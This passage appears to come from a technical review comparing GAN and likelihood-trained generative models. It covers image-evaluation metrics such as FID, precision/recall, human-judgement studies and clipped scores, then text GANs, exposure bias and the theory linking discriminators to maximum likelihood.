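If a generator has learned the true distribution of each class, a classifier trained on its pictures should do as well as one trained on photographs. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) tested this in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated picture of the same class, trained a standard classifier (ResNet-50) on the generated pictures, and measured how often its top prediction was correct on real photographs.

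| Training pictures | Accuracy on real photographs | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.09% | 2.47 |
| Real photographs after compression by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.90% | 8.69 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83% | 38.05 |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 2.0 | 40.98% | 28.67 |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 1.5 | 42.65% | 11.78 |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 1.0 | 39.07% | 7.42 |
| BigGAN-deep, τ = 0.2 | 5.11% | 20.75 |

Their FIDs differ somewhat from those in the first table for the same models, so they are best compared with each other. VQ-VAE-2 beat BigGAN-deep at its best truncation by 12 percentage points, although VQ-VAE-2's FID was three times as high. At 128 by 128 pixels, a hierarchical autoregressive model beat BigGAN-deep by 13 points, although its FID was 46.05 and BigGAN-deep's was 4.22.

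A classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's pictures got every real photograph wrong in four classes (balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas). A classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's pictures got some photographs right in every class, and did better than the BigGAN-deep classifier in 87.6% of classes. Lack of variety in the GAN's pictures is a likely reason, because reducing τ to 0.2 makes them cleaner but nearly useless for training.

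The second row of the table helps to explain VQ-VAE-2's very poor FID and its precision of 0.36. Ravuri and Vinyals passed real photographs through its encoder and decoder. The results looked almost identical to the originals and lowered the classifier's accuracy by only three points, but their FID of 8.69 was worse than that of BigGAN-deep at τ = 1. So FID heavily penalises the loss of fine detail in the decoder, and precision probably does too. *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2* (2019) reports that the model has only slightly lower precision than BigGAN, and higher recall, when it discards samples that a classifier scores poorly. It also reports that the accuracy score rose from 54.83% to 58.74% when the test used real photographs that had gone through the same compression.

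The table also lets us compare the distributions the two kinds of training produced without truncation or guidance. BigGAN-deep has an FID of 28.67 at τ = 2, where it is practically untruncated, while unguided ADM has an FID of 10.94. The two papers' procedures give slightly different numbers, but the difference is less than one point for BigGAN-deep at τ = 1, so the ranking looks safe. Without truncation, the GAN was much further from the data than its headline FID suggests.

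Likelihood-trained models don't always do better on the accuracy test. On CIFAR-10, Ravuri and Vinyals got 71.87% from BigGAN and 76.35% from another GAN, but only 64.02% from PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. Real photographs gave 92.58%. The VQ-VAE-2 result on ImageNet may therefore be due as much to a good architecture as to the objective.

The test also misses some flaws. A generator that memorised the training set would get a perfect result, and so, in principle, would one that mixed real pictures with noise, like the mixture of Theis and colleagues. Usefulness also depends on the task. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated pictures to the real training set instead of replacing it, only BigGAN-deep's pictures at low truncation helped. They improved the classifier by about 0.2 points on a looser measure, which accepts the correct label anywhere among its five best guesses. VQ-VAE-2's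 pictures made the classifier worse.

### One-step sampling or the adversarial objective?

GANs differ from diffusion models in how they generate images as well as in their objective. A GAN uses a single pass through the network, whereas ADM uses 250. The single pass alone could cause GANs' low recall. The generator has to map a continuous noise distribution to many separate kinds of image, so its output must change very steeply between kinds. If training limits that steepness, the generator either produces in-between images or omits some kinds. Zheng and colleagues note that generating in many steps places weaker constraints on the smoothness of each pass.

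Reducing the number of sampling steps has a small effect. When Dhariwal and Nichol ran their guided model with 25 steps instead of 250, precision fell from 0.82 to 0.81 and recall from 0.52 to 0.49. We need one-step models without a discriminator to separate the two explanations properly.

Drifting Models are such a case. During training, the generator draws a batch of pictures, and each generated picture x gets a direction in which to move,

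V(x) = m_data(x) − m_model(x).

The first term is a weighted average of real pictures and the second a weighted average of other generated pictures. The weights are proportional to exp(−distance/T), so nearby pictures count most, and the constant T sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. Real pictures attract x and generated ones repel it. The training step moves the generator's output from x towards x + V(x). If the generated distribution matches the real one, the two averages cancel and the pictures stop moving. When Deng and colleagues upset this balance by doubling the attraction, the FID in a short training run rose from 8.46 to 86.16. Removing the repulsion raised it to 177.14.

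The smaller latent Drifting Model reached a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.62 in one step. Linear interpolation between SiT's two points gives about the same recall at that precision, but SiT takes 250 steps. The Drifting Model's generator has 133 million parameters, fewer than StyleGAN-XL's 166 million, so size doesn't explain the result either. One-step sampling therefore can't be what limits GANs to a recall of 0.28 or 0.53.

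*ROMS-IMLE* (2026) supports this on CIFAR-10. Its method is one of a family that pulls the nearest generated image towards each real image, so that every real image has a generated one near it.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMS-IMLE | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Mean Flows | 1 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Consistency training | 1 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| DDIM (diffusion) | 100 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

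Recall ranges from poor to very good among three one-step models trained without a GAN's objective. A training method built around nearest neighbours has an advantage on scores that are also built from nearest neighbours, so its 0.80 may be inflated. Its FID on ImageNet was an ordinary 4.16, or 2.56 after it rejected some of its samples.

This leaves the objective as the more likely cause, but the models also differ in what they generate. StyleGAN-XL generates pixels directly, while the best Drifting Model generates a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder then expands. The small Drifting Model that generates pixels has a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.56, against 0.78 and 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL, so most of the difference in recall disappears when both models generate pixels. R3GAN's recall was close to that of diffusion models, which also suggests that an adversarial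 objective doesn't force recall to be low.

Removing the discriminator doesn't guarantee variety either. Han and colleagues trained a Drifting Model on faces that were 95% people aged 55 or over and 5% children, and it generated almost no children. Each batch of 64 real faces included about three children. Because a real face's weight shrinks with its distance from a generated face, those three had little influence on generated faces that already looked old. W-Flow still generated children because it computes a transport plan that matches the whole batch of generated faces to the whole batch of real ones, and every real face must receive its share.

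Han and colleagues were testing a competitor's method, with a small network, on a case chosen to expose this weakness. Deng and colleagues, however, had found that their method recovered both peaks in a toy problem even when all the samples started on one. Still, the face results show that a model can have good recall on ImageNet and drop a minority elsewhere. ImageNet training also hides part of the problem, because the researchers specify the class of each image, so the model doesn't have to learn how often each class occurs.

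### Discriminators inside likelihood-trained models

The contrast between the families is weaker than it looks in the table, because several of the "likelihood" models contain a network that was trained against a discriminator. DiT, SiT and the latent Drifting Models produce a grid of 32 × 32 × 4 numbers, which the decoder of a compressor called SD-VAE turns into a picture of 256 × 256 × 3 numbers, 48 times as many. SD-VAE was trained to reproduce photographs, with two further losses to keep the results from looking blurred. One was a perceptual loss, which compares the features that another network extracts from the original and the copy. The other was an adversarial loss from a discriminator applied to small patches of the image.

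The likelihood-trained part determines what is in the picture, such as whether there is a person next to the fish, and the decoder fills in details such as fur and scales. DiT and SiT therefore probably owe their high recall mainly to likelihood-type training, and some of their precision to the decoder's discriminator. VQ-VAE-2, whose blurry decoder had no discriminator, shows how much the lack of one could reduce precision in 2019.

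Diffusion models that work directly on pixels, without a compressor, show that a low FID no longer requires a discriminator. ADM is an early example. Among later models, Deng and colleagues list an FID of 1.38 for SiD2, which takes 512 steps, and *Pixel-Space Diffusion via Observation Operators* (2026) reports 1.52. Both are well below StyleGAN-XL's 2.30. Adversarial methods can still improve a finished likelihood-trained model. For example, Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced VAR's FID from 1.92 to 1.73.

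Neither version of Drifting Models has a discriminator, but both depend on a frozen network to extract features. Deng and colleagues couldn't get the method to work on ImageNet without one. Their best feature network had some training in classifying ImageNet images, and the network used to compute FID was also trained on that task. Without that training, the large model's FID rose from 1.54 to 1.72, so the advantage it gave was small.

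*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) goes further and continues training finished generators on a Fréchet distance, the same kind of formula as FID. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) avoids such losses and reports one of the lowest FIDs so far with a few-step generator. A lower FID needn't mean a closer match in other respects. When Deng and colleagues replaced the FID's classifier with DINO, a network that learned its features without labels, the best guidance strength for their large model changed from 1 to 2.

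## What human judges showed about the measures

People can judge whether a picture looks real without using a feature network, so their judgements are a check on FID. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran the largest study of this kind that they knew of. It covered 41 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, or images of bedrooms or faces, including diffusion models, GANs, VAEs, a normalizing flow and transformers that predict image codes.

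Each of the 1,036 paid participants judged one model. After 40 practice images, they saw 200 more, one at a time, and labelled each as real or fake. They knew half were real and learned the correct answer after each response. The human error rate is the share of the 200 they got wrong, so a model whose images nobody could tell from photographs would score 50%. At least 25 people judged each model, which gave standard errors of about one to two percentage points.

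The distance in the last column below uses the same formula as FID, but with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on 142 million images. Lower is better for both distances.

| Data | Model | Family | Human error rate | FID | DINOv2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 28.6% | 2.80 | 79 |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 15.3% | 2.91 | 215 |
| ImageNet | BigGAN-deep | GAN | 15.8% | 7.94 | 401 |
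| ImageNet | ADM, unguided | Diffusion | 26.6% | 11.84 | 203 |
| Bedrooms | Projected GAN | GAN | 14.2% | 2.23 | 636 |
| Bedrooms | DDPM | Diffusion | 26.7% | 5.18 | 230 |
| Faces | InsGen | GAN | 25.5% | 3.46 | 436 |
| Faces | Projected GAN | GAN | 12.0% | 3.46 | 592 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT have almost the same FID, but people made nearly twice as many mistakes telling DiT's images from real ones. Unguided ADM also fooled people much more often than StyleGAN-XL, although its FID was four times as high. People's error rates were significantly higher for diffusion models than for GANs on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, but there was no significant difference on faces.

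Stein and colleagues tested 17 measures with nine feature networks. None of the common measures correlated strongly with human judgement when computed from Inception features, except on CIFAR-10. Rank correlations calculated from the published scores show how well each distance reproduces the human ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Data | Models | FID | DINOv2 distance |
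|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| Bedrooms | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| Faces | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Changing the feature network makes a large difference on ImageNet and bedrooms but none on faces. With so few models, one unusual model can shift the correlations. The ImageNet set includes a copy of DiT with deliberately strong guidance, and without it the two correlations are 0.14 and 0.81.

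### Could variety explain the disagreement?

FID depends on variety as well as realism, whereas the participants judged only realism. Diffusion models would deserve a worse FID if they made convincing pictures with little variety. Stein and colleagues tested this by computing the Vendi score, an effective number of different images, within each ImageNet class. A hundred images score 1 if they are identical and 100 if they are completely dissimilar. The results showed that variety doesn't explain the disagreement between FID and the participants. GigaGAN, a large GAN, had a better FID than most of the diffusion models, even though its Vendi score was much further from the real photographs' score than most of theirs were.

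They also checked whether people mistake unusual photographs for fakes, because that would penalise models that produce varied images. On ImageNet and faces, they found no correlation between how rare a real photograph was and how often people called it fake. They found small correlations on the other two datasets and attributed them to flaws in the data, such as computer-rendered rooms among the bedroom photographs.

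The DINOv2 distance also has a weakness, as it responded much less than FID when a model's images lost variety. When Stein and colleagues raised DiT's guidance from 1.5 to 4, the human error rate rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, but the Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell from 14.2 to 5.6, compared with 15.9 for real photographs. FID rose from 2.80 to 17.24, while the DINOv2 distance rose only from 79 to 99, still the second best of the eleven models.

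Guidance affected ADM differently, halving the FID at scale 1 with no clear change in the human error rate (24.8% with guidance and 26.6% without, a difference within sampling error). If guidance lowered the FID mainly by removing malformed pictures, people should have found the guided pictures harder to recognise as fake.

### ImageNet classes inside FID

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, explain how FID can improve without the pictures looking better. FID uses the 2,048 features from just before the final layer of Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A single linear step turns these features into class scores, so they mostly carry information that helps to tell those classes apart. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, but it has classes for seat belts, bow ties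 and mortarboards.

To find out which parts of an image affect FID, researchers computed the statistics for 49,999 generated images, added one more, and measured how FID responded to changes in each region of that image. For faces, the most influential regions were usually outside the face, where Inception-v3 had detected an object such as a seat belt. ImageNet has classes for cats but not for faces, and in cat images the influential regions were more often on the animal.

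They then tried to lower FID without changing the generator, a StyleGAN2 trained on faces. In their simplest method, they classified its pictures with Inception-v3 and kept only as many in each class as there were among the real photographs. If too many generated faces were classified as "bow tie", they discarded the surplus. This reduced FID from 5.30 to 4.70.

In a stronger method, the researchers gave each of 250,000 generated faces a weight and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise FID. They then drew 50,000 faces with probabilities proportional to the weights, and FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 (66%). When they recomputed the distance for the same selection with other feature networks, it fell by 37% with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, by 13% with SwAV, which learned from ImageNet photographs without labels, and by only 4% with CLIP, which learned to match images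 with captions. Faces with high and low weights had visible flaws about equally often, so the method hadn't simply removed the flawed ones.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement was imperceptible. That is reasonable for image quality, but the selection may have brought the images slightly closer to the true distribution. If 5% of real portraits include a bow tie, a generator that puts one in 10% of its portraits has the wrong distribution, even if every portrait looks perfect. The small improvement with CLIP is consistent with a modest gain of this kind but does not support a 66% improvement.

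A GAN can make similar gains during training if its discriminator uses ImageNet features. In Projected GANs, a frozen ImageNet classifier extracts features from real and generated images, and the discriminator learns to tell the two apart using those features. The generator therefore learns to match the ImageNet features of real images, and FID then uses another ImageNet classifier to measure that match.

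Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared faces from versions of Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2 with similar FID and recall. The Projected FastGAN faces were visibly more distorted, and when the Fréchet distance was computed with CLIP features, StyleGAN2's was about 40% lower. An earlier human study by the inventors of Projected GANs had also found that Projected GAN's faces were worse and less varied than StyleGAN2's, even though Projected GAN had a much better FID. In Stein and colleagues' face results, InsGen and Projected GAN both had an FID of 3.46, but people misjudged 25.5% of images in the InsGen test and 12.0% in the Projected GAN test.

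In these cases, an adversarially trained model did well on a proxy without a matching gain in realism, but the cause is less certain. StyleGAN-XL's discriminator is built on pretrained ImageNet features, which may help explain why its FID was excellent while its human ratings were poor. The features probably don't explain the poor ratings, since BigGAN-deep doesn't use them and fooled people about as rarely. Neither study trained the same architecture with and without ImageNet features, so other differences between the GANs may have contributed.

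Drifting Models and fine-tuning on Fréchet distances carry the same risk as adversarial training because they also train generators to match a network's features. Replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 would remove the problem only briefly if developers began training against DINOv2 features.

### What nearest-neighbour scores miss

Precision and recall usually rely on ImageNet classifiers too, but better features wouldn't fix all their faults. Suppose each picture is described by a single number. Five real dogs are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and five real cats are at 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104. A generator produces nine dogs, evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and one cat at 102. With k = 4, the ball around each real picture reaches the farthest real picture of the same animal.

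Coverage is perfect because the single generated cat lies inside the balls of all five real cats. Recall is also perfect, because the generated cat's fourth-nearest generated neighbour is a dog at position 2.5, which gives the cat a ball of radius 99.5 that contains every real cat.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1.0 |
| Recall | 1.0 |
| Density | 1.25 |
| Coverage | 1.0 |

Yet half the real pictures are cats, and the generator produces a cat only 10% of the time. It covers the dogs' full 50% share but only 10 percentage points of the cats' 50%, so a score that accounted for these proportions would be 0.6.

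Outliers cause errors on real data as well. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) examines Residual Flow, a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10. People found its images the easiest to recognise as fake, with an error rate of 8.8%, yet its density was 2.47, when a perfect model's expected value is 1. Of the 50,000 balls around real images, 48,373 contained no generated image, and four contained more than 10,000 each. Those four were centred on unusual photographs, including a camouflaged cat and a horse that seemed to have two legs. Precision was misleading too. With DINOv2 features, Stein and colleagues measured a precision of 0.87 for this flow and 0.75 for PFGM++, one of the two diffusion models that people found most convincing.

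Both problems can get worse in high dimensions. The volume of a ball grows as its radius raised to the number of dimensions, so doubling the radius multiplies the volume by about 1,000 in ten dimensions, and by far more in the 1,024 dimensions of DINOv2's features. A serious error in one feature can also be hard to detect among the others. Two random points from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions have a squared distance of about 2,000, and moving one of them by 3 units in a single dimension adds only about 9. In one test by Räisä and colleagues, real and generated data did not overlap in one dimension but matched in many others. Every fidelity and coverage measure that Salvy and colleagues ran on this test failed, including their own.

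### Clipped scores and matching

Salvy and colleagues propose replacing density with Clipped Density, which limits the effect of outliers. It shrinks any ball larger than the median to the median radius, and it caps each generated picture's contribution at 1, so good pictures can't compensate for bad ones. It then divides the result by the score real data gets. With the smaller balls, Residual Flow's score falls from 2.47 to 0.00.

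Clipped Coverage counts how many generated pictures fall in the ball around each real picture, up to k, instead of checking for just one. In the example, each dog's ball is full and each cat's contains one of the four pictures required, so the raw score is (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.25)/10 = 0.625. A final calibration makes the score fall in proportion to the share of useless samples. Before calibration, ten samples from a perfect generator would average 0.79, seven would average 0.64 and six 0.57. The raw score of 0.625 is between the averages for six and seven, so the calibrated score is between 0.6 and 0.7.

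Salvy and colleagues applied both measures to the pictures from the human study, using DINOv2 features, and reported that diffusion models outperformed GANs on every dataset. These are the best Clipped Density scores in each family, leaving out the strongly guided DiT:

| Data | Diffusion | GAN | VAE, flow or transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
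| Bedrooms | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Faces | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The ranking applies to the best models but not to every pair. On bedrooms, StyleGAN scored 0.48, higher than two older diffusion models (0.44 and 0.32). On faces, a VAE scored highest, although people found its pictures the least convincing, with an error rate of 8.8%. Clipped Density did not correlate significantly with human judgement on faces, but the correlation exceeded 0.8 on the other three datasets.

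Salvy and colleagues interpret a score of 0.4 as equivalent to a set with 40% good samples and 60% bad ones. The bad samples used to check the scale were images of pure noise, so the score measures how much noise would do equal damage in DINOv2's features, not how many pictures a person would reject. PFGM++, for example, scored 0.39 on CIFAR-10, even though people misjudged 43.6% of images there, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

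*CADMA* (2026) argues that recall and coverage are too generous because one generated picture can count for many real ones. Its method finds the largest possible number of pairs of real and generated pictures, where each picture is used at most once and the generated picture lies in the real one's ball. In the example, there are five dog pairs and one cat pair, so the score is 6/10 = 0.6. The four unpaired real cats give a "mode dropping" score of 0.4, and the four unpaired generated dogs give a "mode collapse" score of 0.4.

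In four tests with a known correct answer, this score had an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.035 for Clipped Coverage, 0.209 for ordinary coverage and 0.213 for recall. Clipped Coverage did slightly better in one of the four tests. *CADMA* applied the method to StyleGAN-XL's CIFAR-10 pictures and found too many red cars, too few ostrich-like birds, and no good match for some roosters and old-fashioned aircraft.

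### Which findings survive

On the older measures, BigGAN-deep had very high precision and very low recall compared with diffusion models. Stein and colleagues recomputed both scores with DINOv2 features:

| Pictures | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| ADM, unguided | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
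| Held-out photographs | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The GANs' advantage in precision disappears. BigGAN-deep had led unguided ADM by 0.87 to 0.69, but here they are level, and people found ADM's pictures more convincing. BigGAN-deep's recall is still low. StyleGAN-XL comes much closer to the diffusion models on recall, but is well behind DiT on coverage. These scores still have the faults of nearest-neighbour measures, and Stein and colleagues found that recall and coverage partly reflect realism. Tests that don't use these scores give stronger support for the view that GANs leave things out. For example, people were missing from generated church scenes, and classifiers learned poorly from BigGAN-deep's pictures.

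Diffusion models generally did best with human judges, but this doesn't mean that likelihood training did. On CIFAR-10, people misjudged 43.7% of images in the test of the best diffusion model and 39.9% for the best GAN, but only 13.1% for the VAE and 8.8% for the flow. Transformers trained to predict image codes did no better than GANs on ImageNet or bedrooms. On faces, however, the best GAN, StyleNAT, reached 29.9% and the only diffusion model 18.6%. That diffusion model may have been at a disadvantage, because Stein and colleagues measured an FID of 8.11 for it, against a published 4.98, and could not find the reason.

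## Text: adversarial training against next-word prediction

Language models compute the probability of a text exactly, so the usual practical reason for using a GAN doesn't apply to them. Researchers still tried adversarial training on text because the likelihood-trained models of the mid-2010s often produced poor text. Huszár (2015) blamed the likelihood objective for such failures in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*.

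A likelihood-trained model learns to predict the next word of a real text, but when it generates, it has to continue its own text. Because of this mismatch, called exposure bias, it often drifts into nonsense after one unlikely word. One remedy, scheduled sampling, replaces some words in the training text with the model's own guesses. Huszár proved that the true distribution does not minimize this objective. Suppose the data consists of "New York" and "Los Angeles", equally often, and the first word always comes from the model. That word is then independent of the real second word, so the model does best by giving "York" and "Angeles" equal probability, whatever the first word is. As a result, it writes "New Angeles" a quarter of the time.

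Huszár argued that a model should maximise E_model[log p_data(x)], because readers with an accurate sense of the language find a text odd when its true probability is low. A model could do this by repeating the single most probable sentence, so he added the model's entropy to reward variety. The sum is minus the reverse KL. Nobody can compute reverse KL from a finite sample, but adversarial training can approximate a weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges between forward and reverse KL as the weight changes.

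This argument is about which errors readers mind, and it matters only when the model doesn't reach the true distribution. Much also depends on the entropy term, which a reader can't check by judging one text at a time.

### From gradient to reward

In an image GAN, a small change to the generator's weights slightly changes the pixels, which slightly changes the discriminator's score, so the generator can be trained by backpropagating from the score to the weights. A text generator computes a probability for each word and then draws a word from those probabilities. If the probability of "cat" rises from 0.300 to 0.301, the draw almost always gives the same word as before, and occasionally a different one. Because the word never changes by a small amount, the gradient can't be backpropagated through the draw.

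Text GANs therefore mostly treat the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning, which needs only the score of the text that the generator produced. For any fixed reward R(x),

∇E_model[R(x)] = E_model[R(x) ∇log p_model(x)].

The generator samples texts, the discriminator scores them, and the update raises the log-probability of each text in proportion to its score. This gradient estimate is unbiased but very noisy.

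The reward determines which divergence the generator reduces. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) point out in *Training language GANs from Scratch* that the reward p_data(x)/p_model(x) gives exactly the likelihood gradient. Using the logarithm of that ratio as the reward gives the gradient for reducing reverse KL. In both cases, an optimal discriminator D supplies the ratio as D/(1 − D). The first reward also produces the extremely noisy gradient that Goodfellow described for GANs.

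Researchers who train robots and game players by example use the same construction. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and its score becomes the learner's reward. In the same year, Finn and colleagues tied this idea to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. A common version assumes that the expert produces behaviour x with probability p_r(x) = exp(r(x))/Z, where r is the unknown reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Finn and colleagues gave the discriminator the form

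D(x) = p_r(x) / (p_r(x) + p_model(x)),

and showed that training it to classify is equivalent to fitting r by maximum likelihood. The learner then maximises log D − log(1 − D), which equals r(x) − log Z − log p_model(x). On average this is the inferred reward plus the learner's entropy, up to a constant, so the learner reduces reverse KL to p_r. The whole procedure combines a likelihood fit for the reward with a reverse-KL fit for the learner. (Reward models fitted to human comparisons also supply a learned reward, but they learn from people's judgements instead of an expert's examples.)

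### Text GANs and temperature

Researchers compared early text GANs on a synthetic benchmark. A small network with random weights, called the oracle, generated the training data, so they could compute the true probability of any text. They scored each generator by the average of −log p_oracle over its samples. This is Huszár's measure without the entropy term, so a generator could rank first by repeating one probable text.

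Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed how easily this happens. They lowered the temperature α of a likelihood-trained model when sampling from it. The temperature setting raises each word's probability to the power 1/α, then rescales the results to add up to one. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes word probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

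| Generator | Average −log p_oracle (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood, α = 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood, α = 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood, α = 0.001 | 4.58 |

At a sampling temperature of α = 1, the likelihood-trained model scores worse than every GAN. Lowering α to 0.4, with no further training, makes it score better than all of them. At α = 0.001 it has the best score in the table, even though it produces the same text every time.

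Caccia and colleagues therefore compared models over a range of temperatures, measuring quality and diversity at each. They used news sentences as the real data. One measure of quality was BLEU-5, which is based on how many of a generated sentence's word sequences, up to five words long, also occur in real text. Self-BLEU-5 is calculated the same way but compares the sentence with the model's other sentences, so a lower value means more variety.

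| Source of the sentences | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood, α = 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood-trained model beat LeakGAN and TextGAN on both measures here. SeqGAN's output was more varied at this setting, but over the whole range of temperatures the likelihood-trained model had better quality than every GAN at the same level of diversity. On the synthetic data, only cooperative training, whose objective is similar to likelihood, did equally well.

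Caccia and colleagues gave GANs a fair chance by building their own from the best ideas in earlier papers and searching 300 combinations of settings, six times as many as for the likelihood-trained model. The best GANs had the smallest learning rate and a long period of likelihood training beforehand, so adversarial training had changed them least. The generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Lowering the temperature has much the same effect, which explains why text GANs had looked better in comparisons of quality alone. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) also found likelihood training best, using measures that combine quality and diversity in one number.

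BLEU is a weak measure of quality, though. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used it to test a simple model that only counts sequences of up to five words. The model scored 20.67, against 20.73 for the training data, although its sentences were very poor. Caccia and colleagues got the same ranking from a second pair of tests. In one, a language model trained on real text scores the generated text, and in the other, one trained on generated text scores real text. Both scoring models were trained by likelihood, so the tests may favour models trained the same way.

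Nearly all of these GANs started from a likelihood-trained model, but de Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained ScratchGAN without likelihood pretraining. Their discriminator scored the text after every word instead of once at the end. The reward for each word was 2D − 1, where D was the discriminator's estimated probability that the text so far was real. Very large batches reduced the noise in the gradient, and none of 50 repeated runs collapsed.

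ScratchGAN generates text word by word, so it has an exact likelihood, like the normalizing flows in the 2017 experiments. Its perplexity on held-out news sentences was 154, compared with 42 for a likelihood-trained network. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p per word, so a perplexity of 154 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 154 words. The difference in forward KL is log(154/42), or 1.3 nats per word, which is 26 nats over a 20-word sentence. As with the flows, the average doesn't show how the error is distributed. For example, the whole difference could come from a tenth of the words having log-probabilities that are 13 nats too low.

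ScratchGAN did slightly better than the likelihood-trained model on another measure, for which de Masson d'Autume and colleagues turned each sentence into a list of numbers with a sentence-encoding network and applied the FID formula. They had also used this distance to choose their best models. The language-model scores suggested that the likelihood-trained model's sentences were more varied. Perplexity is the better guide to the true distribution here because it is a form of held-out likelihood.

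### Turning a successful test into a better likelihood

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, gave a theoretical reason for these results. Let f(x) be the output of a test, between 0 and 1, with high values for texts that look generated. The test's advantage is a = E_model[f] − E_data[f]. If a is positive, define a new model by

p_new(x) = p_model(x) · exp(−a f(x)) / Z,

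where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The new model makes suspicious texts less likely, and its average log-probability on the data is higher by at least a²/2.

The proof starts from the change in average log-probability, −a E_data[f] − log Z. Adding and subtracting a E_model[f] turns this into a² − (a E_model[f] + log Z). Since log Z ≤ Z − 1 and exp(−t) ≤ 1 − t + t²/2 for t ≥ 0, the term in parentheses is at most a² E_model[f²]/2, which is at most a²/2 because f never exceeds 1.

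Suppose 60% of real texts pass a test and only 50% of generated ones do. Set f = 1 for texts that fail, so that a = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The theorem guarantees a gain of 0.005 nats, and the weights in the formula actually give about 0.009. The best weights multiply the probability of each passing text by 1.2 and of each failing text by 0.8. The probabilities still add up to one, and forward KL falls by

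0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 ≈ 0.020 nats.

Now 60% of generated texts pass, so this test no longer distinguishes the two sources, and a discriminator would need a different one. Conversely, under mild conditions, if another model has a better likelihood than the current one, the ratio of their probabilities gives a test with a positive advantage.

In models whose last step is a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), the new factor adds one term to the score. If the model already contains every feature that the discriminator can use, the gradient of forward KL with respect to each feature's weight equals that feature's advantage. A GAN that reached its optimum would therefore find the same solution as maximum likelihood, but less directly.

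Z is hard to compute in practice because it is a sum over every possible text, and the 5,700 words of the news dataset allow about 10^75 texts of 20 words. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid this sum by testing one word at a time. The discriminator sees the beginning of a real text and has to tell the real next word from a generated one, so each Z is a sum over the vocabulary only. Every round in which the discriminator has an advantage of at least ε improves the log-likelihood by at least ε²/2 per word, and the total improvement can't exceed the initial loss. A model that starts by choosing uniformly among 5,700 words has a loss of 8.65 nats per word, so the procedure needs at most about 1,730 rounds to reach ε = 0.1.

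This version always starts from real text, so it doesn't directly address exposure bias. A model whose next word is hard to tell from the real one can still produce unrealistic text over a page of its own writing. The whole-text theorem covers that case, but it requires the enormous sum.

The equivalence fails when the model family can't include the reweighted model. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of modeling people's ages with a uniform distribution from 0 to m. Maximum likelihood has to choose m = 119, the age of the oldest living person when they wrote, because any smaller value gives that person probability zero. This model puts about 17% of people over 100, which makes it very easy to distinguish from the real population. A model with a smaller m would be harder to distinguish but would have infinite forward KL.

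It can also fail when the generator raises its pass rate in another way. In the example above, the generator could keep its old distribution for 80% of its output and repeat a single passing text for the other 20%. Its pass rate would again be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60%. But almost every real text would become a fifth less probable, so forward KL would rise by about 0.22 nats, eleven times as much as the reweighting lowered it. A new discriminator should catch the repetition if it looks at enough samples together or has learned to recognise that text. If a discriminator has only memorised the training texts, reweighting improves the likelihood of those texts but not of new ones.

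### Discriminators for large language models

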